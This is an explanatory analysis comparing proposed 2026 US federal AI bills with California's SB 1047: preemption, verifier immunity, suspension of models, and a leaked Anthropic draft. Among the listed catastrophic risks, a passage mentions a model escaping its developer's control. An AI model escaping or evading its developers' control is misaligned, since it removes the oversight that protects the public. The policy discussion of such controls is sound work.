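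Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its preemption clause covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists what would survive, including common-law remedies, product liability claims, laws that apply generally, and laws about deploying or using AI, so the patient's family could still sue.

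If California had enacted SB 1047, this clause would have preempted the duties that began before training, because they plainly regulate development. The ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model could have survived as a rule about deployment, though developers would have argued that it regulated how they build models.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee the same day.

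The FRONTIER Act has a narrower preemption clause. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. California could argue that a duty of reasonable care is none of these, and that it could therefore still pass a version of SB 1047 without the published protocols, audits and incident reports. The summary says that the bill preserves generally applicable laws but, unlike the summary of the June draft, does not mention common-law remedies. Negligence law is generally applicable, so it would probably survive, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming it in the bill as one of the laws preserved.

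The bill also contains a standard close to SB 1047's. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the weighing in the Hand formula, but a private verifier would do it instead of a court. The verifier could therefore find two afternoons of testing inadequate even if the developer had promised no more.

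A bad assessment alone would not take the model off the market. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The federal and participating state attorneys general could also seek up to $1 million per violation per day, so a two-month violation could cost about $60 million, 60 times the maximum under SB 53.

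The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest liability shield to verifiers. The bill (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Without some protection, a verifier that earned a few million dollars in fees might face claims for billions, and few organisations would take the work. But this immunity removes most of the financial risk of a careless assessment, so the main pressure on a verifier to be thorough is the possible loss of its licence.

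On 7 October, Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to the Targeted News Service). It would help people harmed by AI agents to sue the developers. It could help a pensioner whose bank account an agent emptied, for example. It is compatible with the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers before harm occurs. By itself, the CLAIM Act would not replace the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to go to court before anyone was hurt.

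Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

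Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a judge deciding whether to block a model under the draft bill would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

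The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would rule out the kind of injunction SB 1047 allowed and would probably defeat the four nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development. Bonta's case might survive, since he wants OpenAI to test its models more safely and has not asked a court to suspend one.

Anthropic has good reason to want the government to prove its case to a judge, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. But a judge can protect a company from arbitrary orders and still hear about more than the drawbacks of blocking a model. The proposal's narrow power to act before a catastrophe resembles what Anthropic asked of California in July 2024. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the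 company would revise it.

The proposal closest to SB 1047 is a draft Senate bill from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises terms that Reuters obtained from people close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

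A duty to design a model "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe could require less than a duty to take reasonable care, because a developer might have the right goal and still work carelessly. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, and the Senate bill displaced similar state duties, a state attorney general would have to rely on older, general laws when the agency chose not to act. SB 1047 would also have depended on one official, California's attorney general, but other states could have passed their own versions. If the Senate bill let state attorneys general enforce the duty, as the FRONTIER Act lets them enforce its rules, it would give all of them much of the power that SB 1047 would have given California's.
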